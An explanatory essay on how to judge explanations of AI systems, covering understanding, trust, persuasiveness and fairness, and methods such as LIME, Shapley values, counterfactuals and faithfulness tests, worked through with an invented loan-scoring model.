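# How to judge whether an explanation of an AI system is good: understanding, trust, persuasiveness and fairness

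## What an explanation of an AI system is, and four ways to call it good

An explanation of an AI system is information that someone gives a person about why the system produced a particular output, or about how it behaves in general. Banks give reasons when they refuse a loan, and online shops print a line such as "Customers who bought this item also bought" under a recommendation. The research field that builds and tests such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI, and its researchers do not agree on how to define an explanation. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) defines it as any information that helps users understand a model, from the logic inside it to facts about the data behind it. This definition is awkward for judging explanations because it excludes information that misleads people. The broader definition in the first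 sentence includes bad explanations as well as good ones.

### Models, features and the people who want explanations

A model here is a rule that turns inputs, called features, into an output. For a loan applicant, the features might be income, debt and time in the current job. The output may be a number, a category or a decision. Developers seldom write the rule by hand. Instead, they train the model by running a program that adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit past cases well, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them.

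A trained model can hold a few such numbers or many billions. People can read the rule when there are only a few. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) point out that decision-makers can understand a simple statistical model, convince the executives who must approve it, and justify its results to shareholders and regulators. Hoffman and colleagues argue that decision-makers can no longer do this with machine learning and deep networks, so someone has to supply an explanation.

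An invented loan model, small enough to check by hand, will serve as the running example:

score = income − debt + 5 × min(years in job, 4)

Income and debt are in thousands, and the bank approves anyone who scores 40 or more. The last term adds five points for each of the first four years in the current job, so it can add at most 20. Applicant A has an income of 42, a debt of 15 and one year in the job. The score is 42 − 15 + 5 = 32, which is eight points short, so the bank refuses the loan. A real lender's model would be trained and would have many more features, but with this one anybody can work out what drove the output and so catch an explanation that gets it wrong.

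Four kinds of people might want an explanation of the refusal. A developer wants to find faults in the model. A decision-maker, here a loan officer, must decide whether to follow the model's output in this case. The applicant wants to know what went wrong and perhaps what to do about it. An auditor, working for the bank or a regulator, wants to know whether the model treats people properly across thousands of cases.

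The same explanation will not suit all of them. Hoffman and colleagues argue that "being an explanation" is an interaction rather than a property of statements, since it depends on what the user already knows and is trying to do. They list questions that prompt people to look for an explanation, including "How does it work?", "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" and "Why didn't it do z?". The formula above answers the developer's question completely. It is more than A needs in order to decide whether to apply again next year. The auditor also needs to know which groups of people tend to have spent only a short time in their jobs, which the formula doesn't show.

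Some systems, such as ad servers and postal code sorters, need no explanation, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Either their mistakes have no serious consequences, or the problem has been studied and tested in practice so well that people trust the system even though it is imperfect. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are needed when the statement of the problem is incomplete. A bank may want its lending to be fair, but fairness may be too abstract to write fully into the system's training objective. An explanation is then one way to reveal the gap between what the bank wants and what the system was trained to do.

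People therefore mostly want explanations for the sake of something else, such as safety, fairness or a better decision. This is largely why "good explanation" has come to mean several different things.

### The four measures, and one false reason

**Understanding** can be objective or perceived. Objective understanding is how well a person shows in a test that they understand a model, for example by predicting its output for a new applicant. Perceived understanding is how well the person says they understand the model.

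**Trust**, or more exactly perceived trust, is a person's stated willingness to depend on the system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. It differs from reliance, which is actually following the system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows good advice and rejects bad advice, so more reliance is not always better.

**Persuasiveness** is how far an explanation raises people's acceptance of an output, whether the output is right or wrong.

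**Fairness** also has two senses. Perceived fairness is how fair people say a system or decision is. This is separate from how fair it is by a stated standard, such as equal approval rates for equally creditworthy groups. An explanation may or may not help people see how fair it is by that standard.

Now suppose the bank writes to A, "We turned you down because your credit history is too short." This reason is false, since the model has no feature for credit history, but it sounds like something banks care about.

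This letter could do very well on most of the measures. It may persuade A to accept the refusal and not complain. When asked, A may say that the decision now makes sense, which is perceived understanding. A may also trust the bank to be competent, and may call the rule fair because it presumably applies to everyone. These reactions are supposition about an invented applicant, but they are plausible.

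The letter fails when someone tests what A has learned from it. Suppose a second applicant has the same income, debt and job tenure as A, but a credit history of twenty years. Based on the letter, A would predict an approval, but the model gives this applicant the same score of 32 and the bank refuses again.

A's own later experience might not expose the error either. If A stays in the job for two more years with the same income and debt, the score rises to 42 − 15 + 15 = 42 and the bank approves the loan. A's credit history has also grown by two years, so the approval would seem to confirm the false reason. But if A moves to a new job at the same pay just before applying again, the years in the job start from zero, the score falls to 27 and the bank refuses, which someone who believed the letter would not have expected.

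If A were instead given a true reason, such as "The model adds five points for each year in your current job, up to four years, and you have only one," A could predict much of the model's behaviour but might also like the model less. People who have changed jobs for better pay or just returned to work after raising a child could reasonably object to the rule, and A might rate it as less fair. A bank that wanted contented customers would count that lower rating as a failure of the explanation, while an auditor looking for questionable rules would count it as a success.

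### Aims borrowed from expert systems and recommender systems

Researchers have wanted explanations to win acceptance since the days of expert systems, an earlier generation of AI programs that drew conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) trace one early list of goals for these systems' explanations to Buchanan and Shortliffe, who named debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion was thus an open and respectable aim from early on. One reason, according to Hoffman and colleagues, is that the developers of early medical systems found that doctors would not take a program's diagnosis on faith.

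The fullest list of aims for explanations came from work on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, books or cameras to customers. Tintarev and Masthoff set out seven aims in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*. The right-hand column matches each aim to the nearest measure defined above, though some of the matches are loose.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | Nearest measure |
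|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | Understanding |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong | None |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system | Trust |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | Appropriate reliance |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | Persuasiveness |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | None |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use | Perceived understanding, in part |

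Tintarev and Masthoff argue that these aims can conflict. A persuasive explanation may be less effective, because it may talk a customer into a film they don't enjoy. Transparency may raise or lower trust, depending on what users think of how the system works. An explanation can also be effective without being transparent. "It is a funny comedy" may help someone choose well even if the system picked the film only by comparing that person's ratings with other people's. They therefore advise deciding on the main aim before designing or evaluating an explanation, and picking a metric that fits it.

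Their metric for effectiveness, taken from Bilgic and Mooney, is an example of such a fit. A person rates a film after reading the explanation, watches the film, then rates it again. The smaller the difference between the two ratings, the more effective the explanation was. If the explanation oversold the film, the first rating will be too high. Tintarev and Masthoff used this approach in four studies of films and cameras to test personalised explanations, which mention the features that a given user cares about. Contrary to their expectations, personalisation made the explanations less effective. It may also have made users more satisfied, so measuring satisfaction alone could have favoured the less effective design.

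A film-goer eventually sees the film, but A cannot try out the loan that the bank refused, so an evaluator of loan explanations needs some other standard for a correct decision. The seven aims also leave out fairness, understandably, since a poor film recommendation wastes the customer's evening but seldom shuts anyone out of anything.

### Three levels of evaluation

A list of aims does not specify what kind of study could show that an explanation meets one of them. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that existing evaluations rested largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

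Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For the loan model, loan officers would decide actual applications with and without explanations, and the evaluator would check whether the explanations helped them catch more of the model's mistakes or discriminate less. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other people do the same task. These studies give the strongest evidence, but they are slow and expensive and require experts' time.

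Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that volunteers without special training can take part. The authors suggest three such tasks:

- In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one.
- In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input, and have to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
- In counterfactual simulation, people see an explanation, an input and an output, and have to say what must change for the model to give a different output.

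These tasks are at the same level but measure different things. A forced choice records which explanation people prefer, which is little evidence of objective understanding. The false letter to A could easily win a forced choice against a dry sentence about job tenure, because the people choosing have no way of knowing which is true, but it would do badly in either simulation task.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a stand-in for quality instead of testing explanations on people. The stand-in might be the number of features that an explanation mentions or the depth of a decision tree (a model in the form of a branching series of questions). This costs little and suits methods that are not yet ready for users. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the class of model is interpretable. A shorter explanation counts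 as better only once somebody has found that people understand it better. A short explanation can also be false, like the letter that names only one cause.

### How people explain things to each other

The proposals so far came from computer scientists. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) objected that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuition of what a good explanation is, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. He argued that the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it is useful to a layperson. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications and identified several properties of everyday explanation, three of which have had the most influence on how explanations are designed.

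Explanations are *contrastive*. When people ask why something happened, they mean why it happened rather than something else they expected. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. The right answer depends on the foil, which people often leave unstated. If A asks "Why did you refuse me?", the foil may be approval. An answer could then cite income, debt or years in the job, because a large enough change in income or debt, or two more years in the job, would have closed the eight-point gap. But A may be thinking of a colleague with the same income and debt and five years in the job, who scored 47 and got the loan. In that case, only the years in the job can explain the refusal. Miller sees contrast as an opportunity as well as a difficulty, because explaining the difference between two cases is easier than listing every cause of one.

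Explanations are *selected*. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes out of many, and known biases affect which ones they pick. If a bank told A only about the debt, its explanation would be true but would leave out the other two terms of the formula.

Explanations are *social*. One person passes knowledge to another, based on what the explainer thinks the other person already knows. Follow-up questions and arguments are a normal part of explaining.

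Miller also found that statistics alone tend not to satisfy people. "Applicants like you default more often" leaves A wondering why, and giving a cause is usually more satisfying. Researchers still build on this account. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) uses it to connect technical explanation methods with the way art historians argue over the meaning of a picture.

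This account of what people ask for and accept is a risky standard of quality, however, because people often accept false explanations. The letter about credit history answers A's implied contrast, selects a single cause and uses terms that an applicant knows. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) concludes that, by such cognitive norms, an explanation may not need to be factual, only satisfactory to the person who receives it.

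Miller acknowledges the problem. He separates explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. He also notes that explainer and receiver may have different goals. He writes that if the aim is to make a person trust the system, convincing that person could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might serve better. The letter to A fits this description rather well if the bank wants to avoid complaints, but A has no reason to want such an explanation.

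### The chain from explanation to performance

Hoffman and colleagues connected several of these measures in one hypothesis. They were working for a research programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and needed ways to tell whether the resulting systems were any good. Their central term is the mental model, which is a user's own understanding of how the AI system works. The hypothesis runs in steps:

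1. Someone gives the user explanations that are good and that the user finds satisfying.
2. These help the user to form a good mental model.
3. The good mental model leads the user to trust the system appropriately and to perform well with it.

They add that appropriate reliance presumably hinges on appropriate trust.

Each step in this chain is a claim that could be false, and Hoffman and colleagues cite findings that cast doubt on it. In one study, people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour any better, which suggests that a single test will not capture a mental model. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and even incorrect, so good performance does not prove good understanding. A later version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), calls the chain "deficient" as a psychological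 model. People seldom make sense of a complex system after one explanation, and their trust does not settle at a single stable value. The later version keeps the chain as a guide to what evaluators should measure and where, which is its best use.

Measuring perceived understanding tests the first step in the chain, from an explanation to a satisfied user. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and they measure it with a short questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They distinguish it from the "goodness" of an explanation, which independent researchers judge with a checklist. Neither the scale nor the checklist would reliably catch the false letter. The seven items on the 2023 checklist cover matters such as detail, completeness and usefulness, but they don't cover faithfulness, which is whether the explanation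 is true of the model, so that needs a separate check.

Tests of objective understanding examine the next link, from the explanation to the user's mental model, usually by having users predict what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues advise also asking users how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it, since a person can guess right for a wrong reason. A would do this by predicting an approval after two more years in the same job.

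Appropriate trust is the next link in the chain after the mental model. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) states that an explanation should raise trust only where higher trust is justified. A loan officer who reads the false letter may trust the model more without having a better mental model of it. An evaluator who asks only how much the officer trusts the system cannot distinguish this from success. The evaluator also has to know when the model is right, and whether the officer relies on it in those cases and not in others. This involves the last link in the chain, the performance of the person and the system together.

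Persuasiveness has no link of its own. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the same DARPA programme, accepts persuasion as one of the goals of explanation but holds that it comes only from understanding how the AI works and what mistakes it can make. This is reasonable as an ideal but doubtful as a prediction, because the letter to A could persuade without producing any understanding. A test of persuasiveness therefore tests whether people go straight from the explanation to acceptance without improving their mental model. The 2018 paper is not fully consistent on this. It proposes that perhaps the most powerful way to evaluate a system is to see how readily prospective users adopt it, but concedes that many of them may be content with shallow explanations. Adoption is a form of acceptance, and a system that gave plausible but false explanations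 could score well on it.

Fairness is missing from the chain too. It fits best as a side branch from the mental model, because people need some idea of the rule before they can judge it, but they also need a standard from outside the system. Mueller and colleagues report a distinction by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Some algorithms are hard to explain because they are secret, and others because they are too complex for a layperson. In other cases people understand how an algorithm works but still want to know how it can be consistent with a legal or moral code. A could memorize the tenure rule, predict every decision the model makes, and still want the bank to explain how the rule is consistent with such a code.

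## What global, local and counterfactual explanations each show and leave out

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs. The tenure rule that A memorized is part of one. A local explanation covers only one output, such as A's refusal. It is often a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to that output. A counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. All three can be true of the same model yet give readers different ideas of it.

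### The rule, a simpler rule, or an average

The most direct global explanation is the model itself. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) call a simple model its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and people can understand it. The loan formula is one such model.

When a model is too large to read, a developer can run it on many inputs and train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to reproduce its outputs. The surrogate can be a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Suppose the surrogate for the loan model is the rule "Approve anyone who earns 45 or more". Both the rule and the model refuse A. But if A stays in the job for two more years on the same income, the model approves the loan and the rule still refuses it. Readers can't tell how often the two disagree unless the developer reports it. *Leveraging Complementary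 AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the things that surrogate rules and trees leave unspecified.

A developer can also report how important each feature is on average. One method is to average the size of each feature's contribution across many outputs, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. A bar chart of these averages is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether more of a feature raises or lowers the score, or how much the feature mattered in any one case.

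### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting the simple model only in the neighbourhood of the input that needs explaining. Their method, LIME, needs no access to the inside of the original model. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME removes words at random. For a picture, it greys out patches.
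2. Run the original model on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original input.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy, π(z) is the weight of that copy, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty so that the explanation cannot use more than a fixed number of features.

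For A, the copies would be imaginary applicants with slightly different incomes, debts and years in the job. This adapts the original method, which switches words or patches on and off. If none of the copies has more than four years in the job, the loan model is an exact weighted sum in that neighbourhood, and LIME would find weights of +1 for each thousand of income, −1 for each thousand of debt and +5 for each year. If some copies have more than four years, where extra time adds nothing, the weight on tenure falls below 5. The explanation therefore depends on how wide a neighbourhood the developer chooses, and nothing about A determines the right width. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that the fitting process itself introduces.

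A local explanation can still expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Using LIME, they found that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. But LIME can only point to the parts of an input that the developer has set it to switch on and off. If those parts are patches of a picture, LIME can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because no single patch accounts for the label.

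### Shapley values: dividing up the difference from a reference

LIME's weights show how A's score would respond to small changes, but not how much each feature contributed to the score of 32. Shapley values show those contributions. They are based on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here, the rule divides the difference between A's score and a reference applicant's score among the features.

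Let the reference be an average applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 10 and three years in the job, who scores 55. Switch the features one at a time from the average applicant's values to A's, and note how much the score changes at each step. The changes may depend on the order of the switches, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and average the results. The formula for the contribution of feature i is

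φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. f(S) is the model's output when the features in S have A's values and the rest keep the reference values. The second bracket is the change in output from adding i to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

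The loan score is a sum, so the order doesn't matter. Income falls from 50 to 42 and contributes −8, debt rises from 10 to 15 and contributes −5, and tenure falls from three years to one and contributes −10. These contributions add up to −23, the change in score from 55 to 32. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, once a developer has settled how to represent a missing feature, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy while also giving missing features no credit and never reducing a feature's credit when the model changes to give it more effect.

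The order does matter if the output is the decision rather than the score. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the features share a difference of −1. Starting from the average applicant, switching both debt and tenure to A's values leaves a score of 40, and switching income and debt leaves 42, which are both still approvals. Of the three pairs, only income and tenure bring a refusal, with a score of 37. Averaged over the six orders, income and tenure contribute −½ each and debt contributes nothing, although debt accounts for five of the points missing from A's score. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found similar disagreements between explanations of a model's probabilities and explanations of its accept-or-reject decisions. Even the most important feature could differ, and they conclude that no model has a unique Shapley explanation.

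The choice of reference applicant matters just as much. The table shows explanations of A's score relative to the average applicant, the colleague with the same income and debt but five years in the job, and an imaginary applicant whose values are all zero.

| Reference (income, debt, years) | Reference score | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (50, 10, 3) | 55 | −8 | −5 | −10 |
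| A's colleague (42, 15, 5) | 47 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| All zeros (0, 0, 0) | 0 | +42 | −15 | +5 |

Every row is correct, and the values in each add up to the gap between A's 32 and the reference score. Yet tenure is the main reason for A's low score in the first two rows and a point in A's favour in the last. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that data in tables rarely has a neutral reference point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attribution fundamentally. The reference corresponds to Miller's foil, the alternative that the person asking had in mind. If a chart doesn't name its reference, the reader has to guess what A is being compared with.

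Some versions fill in the missing features with what one would expect given the known ones, rather than with the values of a single reference applicant. This can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which an unused feature gets as much credit as the used feature it is correlated with. Suppose the bank also holds data on credit history, and people who are new in their jobs tend to have short histories. This version could then attribute A's low score to credit history, just as the false letter did. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the variety of versions makes the proof of uniqueness meaningless. They recommend a version with an explicit baseline, like the one in the table, and offer a separate uniqueness proof for it.

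### Counterfactuals: searching for a nearby input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without asking companies to disclose their models. Their method keeps the model fixed and searches for an input x′ that is close to the real input x but gives the desired output y′. It looks for the x′ that minimises

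λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the output misses the target, and the second is large when x′ is far from the real input. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts. The program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to the target.

To measure the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, then adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of people in the data from the feature's median value, so a change counts for less if people differ a lot on that feature. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones also favours changing only a few features, which makes the result easier to read.

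A needs a score of 40. Changing one feature at a time, and counting whole years, the bank would have approved the loan if A had had

- an income of 50, or
- a debt of 7, or
- three years in the job.

The counterfactual can include a debt of 7 even though the Shapley calculation gave debt no part in the refusal. The Shapley calculation only compared A's debt with the average of 10, whereas the counterfactual search can try values below the average.

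Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. When they measured distance by unweighted squared differences, one answer changed a grade-point average from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6. With the distance they recommend, only the exam scores, and sometimes race, changed. The counterfactuals for the two Black students in their examples included being white. Those for the three white students left race unchanged, although the same network produced all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

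### Many counterfactuals for one refusal, and who picks among them

A could also reach 40 through combinations of changes, such as an income of 46 with a debt of 11, or an income of 45 with two years in the job. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that there are several distinct types of counterfactual, some of them global, and that nearly all existing methods produce one local type.

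Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how the lender converts years in a job into income, because the two have no common unit. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine one lender whose data makes a year equivalent to $5,000 of income and a competitor whose data makes it $10,000. Leaving debt aside, A could either earn 8 thousand more or wait two years. If the bank treats a year as equivalent to 3 thousand, the raise equals about 2.7 years, so the bank will tell A to wait. If it treats a year as equivalent to 5 thousand, the raise equals 1.6 years, so the bank will tell A to earn more. The advice changes at 4 thousand.

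The bank makes this choice, and Barocas and colleagues point out that it may choose in its own interest. A lender that also sets interest rates could tell A how to qualify for the loan that earns the lender most, and A might never learn that a cheaper one was possible. A lender that wanted to give A the most useful advice would need to know about A's health, family and plans, which would seriously intrude on A's privacy.

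Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which lets A choose among them. But giving out more counterfactuals reveals more of the lender's model. From the three single changes, A could already work out that a thousand of income offsets a thousand of debt, and that a year in the job is worth between four and eight thousand of income. Barocas and colleagues doubt that firms will adopt methods that expose their models.

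### What the advice assumes about A's life

A counterfactual changes some features and holds the rest fixed, which people often can't do. Suppose A takes a new job that pays 50. A's years in the job go back to zero, so the score is 50 − 15 + 0 = 35 and the bank refuses again. A would need to earn 55 in the new job. If A instead waits a year and gets a raise to 45, the score is 45 − 15 + 10 = 40 and the bank approves, although A earns less than the income given in the explanation. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with a graph of income and length of employment. They add that an explanation can mislead by leaving out what a person must not change. If the bank mentions only income, A has no reason to think that changing jobs is risky.

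Counterfactual explanations can assume that the spread of the data is enough to put features on a common scale, but applicants care about how much money, effort or time a change would take. Waiting two years may be easy for one applicant and useless to another who needs the money now. A search for easy changes may also hide the fact that a decision depended mostly on something the person can't change, such as race.

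Another assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that the features matter only to this decision. For example, someone who wants a new job for its better health insurance would be unwise to stay in their current job for the sake of a credit score.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two outcomes. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so the advice may be out of date by the time A has followed it. Wachter and colleagues propose that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour even if the model has changed. A trained model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant advised to stay longer in a job could stay too long.

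Wachter and colleagues defend treating the features as independent. They argue that an accurate causal model is extremely hard to build and to explain to the public, and that a counterfactual can still help people find errors in the data held about them. This is a good argument for using counterfactuals to check and contest a decision, but a weaker one for using them as advice, because a new job would change A's income and tenure together.

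### Applicant B, and reading too much into an explanation

Applicant B has an income of 30, a debt of 15 and six years in the job. The score is 30 − 15 + 20 = 35, five points short of approval, so the bank refuses B as well. Two more years in the job wouldn't help B, who already has all 20 points that tenure can give. But someone who has read A's explanations may well expect them to help, because short tenure lost A the most points and two more years would have brought A approval. The explanations of A's refusal are true, but they don't cover B.

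The reverse mistake is to read a global explanation as a local one. Compared with the average applicant, B's contributions are −20 for income, −5 for debt and +5 for tenure. The average sizes of A's and B's contributions are 14 for income, 7.5 for tenure and 5 for debt. A chart of these averages would put income first, so A might wrongly conclude that income lowered A's own score the most.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice what an explanation doesn't tell them. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed them predictions of a person's risk of disease. About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models were simple enough for the researchers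 to be sure the explanations were faithful.

Each participant saw four explanations: the whole model, a chart of global feature importance, a counterfactual, and a decision surface, which maps how the model's prediction for one person changes as two features vary. For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of them.

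When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of participants judged the statement correctly with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the whole model. Participants did much worse when the correct answer was "impossible to infer". The counterfactual had the best result, but only 39% answered correctly with it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three options. "Impossible to infer" was the correct answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average. With feature importance and with the whole model, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who correctly chose "impossible to infer".

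Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading, and that people over-interpret in both directions, from local to global and from global to local. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. On the unsupported statements, their regression found no significant difference between the whole model and either of the two best-understood explanations. Only the counterfactual differed, and people did better with it. For the decision surface and the counterfactual, participants judged whether two features were the most influential for "this person's result", which tests over-reading within a single case, not generalizing beyond it. For the global chart, they judged whether raising a person's values would raise the predicted risk, which the chart doesn't show. This comes closer to testing the global-to-local mistake. For the local-to-global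 mistake, Xuan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Chromik and colleagues.

Two years later, Xuan and colleagues proposed a remedy called complementary explanations. A designer works out what readers are likely to infer wrongly from one explanation and adds another that corrects it. The second explanation should add new information, perhaps at a broader or finer level, and repeat little of the first, but the two must share enough context for readers to connect them. In their example, a feature attribution shows cholesterol as the largest contributor to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack. The patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone is enough. A counterfactual that recommends lower blood pressure and more exercise corrects this, while the attribution keeps the patient from thinking those two factors matter most.

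The same pairing would help A, who would learn that they lost the most points on tenure and that a smaller debt would have been enough. It wouldn't help with B, because both explanations are about A and neither shows that the points for tenure stop after four years. For that, a reader needs part of the global rule, such as "Years after the fourth add nothing." Xuan and colleagues advise against pairing a counterfactual with a chart of global feature importance, because readers may fail to connect one person's case with an overall ranking. The sentence about the fourth year is easier to connect, since A can apply it directly to their own tenure or to B's. It is still unknown whether such pairs reduce misreading in practice, because Xuan and colleagues left user studies to future work.

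## Checking that the explanation is true of the model

Xuan and colleagues could be sure their explanations were faithful because they used two models simple enough to check. Most evaluators have a model that nobody can read and an explanation generated by a program. They need to check whether the explanation is true of the model before they test it on people, because otherwise the results are hard to interpret. Someone who believes the false letter about credit history will predict the loan model's decisions badly, but so will someone who misunderstands a true explanation. The evaluator would need to replace the explanation in the first case and word it more clearly in the second.

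### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that many earlier papers had conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. The letter to A is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. LIME's finding that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting" to recognise atheism looks absurd, but the classifier did rely on it.

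Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model produced the prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it, with legal consequences.

They advise evaluators not to ask people whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who understood the model well enough to answer wouldn't need the explanation, so the ratings can only measure how plausible the explanation seems. Evaluators also shouldn't compare explanations with the reasons people give for the correct answer, because a faithful explanation of a wrong output has to describe the model's mistake.

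An explanation can also improve users' performance without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's output by highlighting random meaningful words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the model at the right times and do better at their task. But the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

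A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue because being convincing is a goal of whoever gives the explanation. Plausibility and faithfulness may still be somewhat related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them across several language models, but the sample was small and another language model scored the plausibility. Even a strong correlation would do little to help A judge whether one particular letter is true.

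### Resetting features

The most common tests change the input and measure how the output changes. If an explanation ranks the features correctly, removing the top one should change the output more than removing any other. An evaluator can delete a word from a text, but a loan application must include some value for income, so the evaluator replaces the applicant's income with a reference value.

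Suppose the bank tells A that debt was the main reason for the refusal. The average applicant (income 50, debt 10, three years in the job) can again serve as the reference for A (income 42, debt 15, one year in the job).

| Feature reset to the average | Calculation | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 42 − 10 + 5 | 37 | Refusal |
| Income | 50 − 15 + 5 | 40 | Approval |
| Years in job | 42 − 15 + 15 | 42 | Approval |

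The bank's explanation fails because resetting debt leaves the refusal in place and changes the score less than resetting either of the other features. An explanation that names tenure passes. One that names income also passes if the evaluator looks only at the decision, although resetting tenure changes the score more.

Evaluators often go on to reset the features one after another, in the order the explanation ranks them. If the order is tenure, income, then debt, A's score rises from 32 to 42, then 50, then 55. If the order is debt, income, then tenure, the score rises from 32 to 37, then 45, then 55. The ranking that produces larger changes early on is better.

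The evaluator can also do the opposite, keeping the top-ranked feature and resetting all the others. Researchers call this a test of sufficiency, and the first kind a test of comprehensiveness. If the evaluator keeps A's one year in the job and resets income and debt, the score is 50 − 10 + 5 = 45, which is an approval. An otherwise average applicant would not have been rejected for short tenure alone. A's rejection also depended on income, as the Shapley calculation for the decision showed. So "tenure was the main reason" passes the comprehensiveness test but fails the sufficiency test, and the evaluator has to decide which sense of "main reason" A needs.

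The reset value can also change whether an explanation passes the test. If the evaluator resets features to zero, removing A's debt raises the score to 42 − 0 + 5 = 47 and A is approved, while setting income or tenure to zero only lowers the score. Debt is the only feature whose reset reverses the refusal, so the explanation passes, although it failed when features were reset to the average applicant's values. A fair test therefore has to use the same reference as the explanation.

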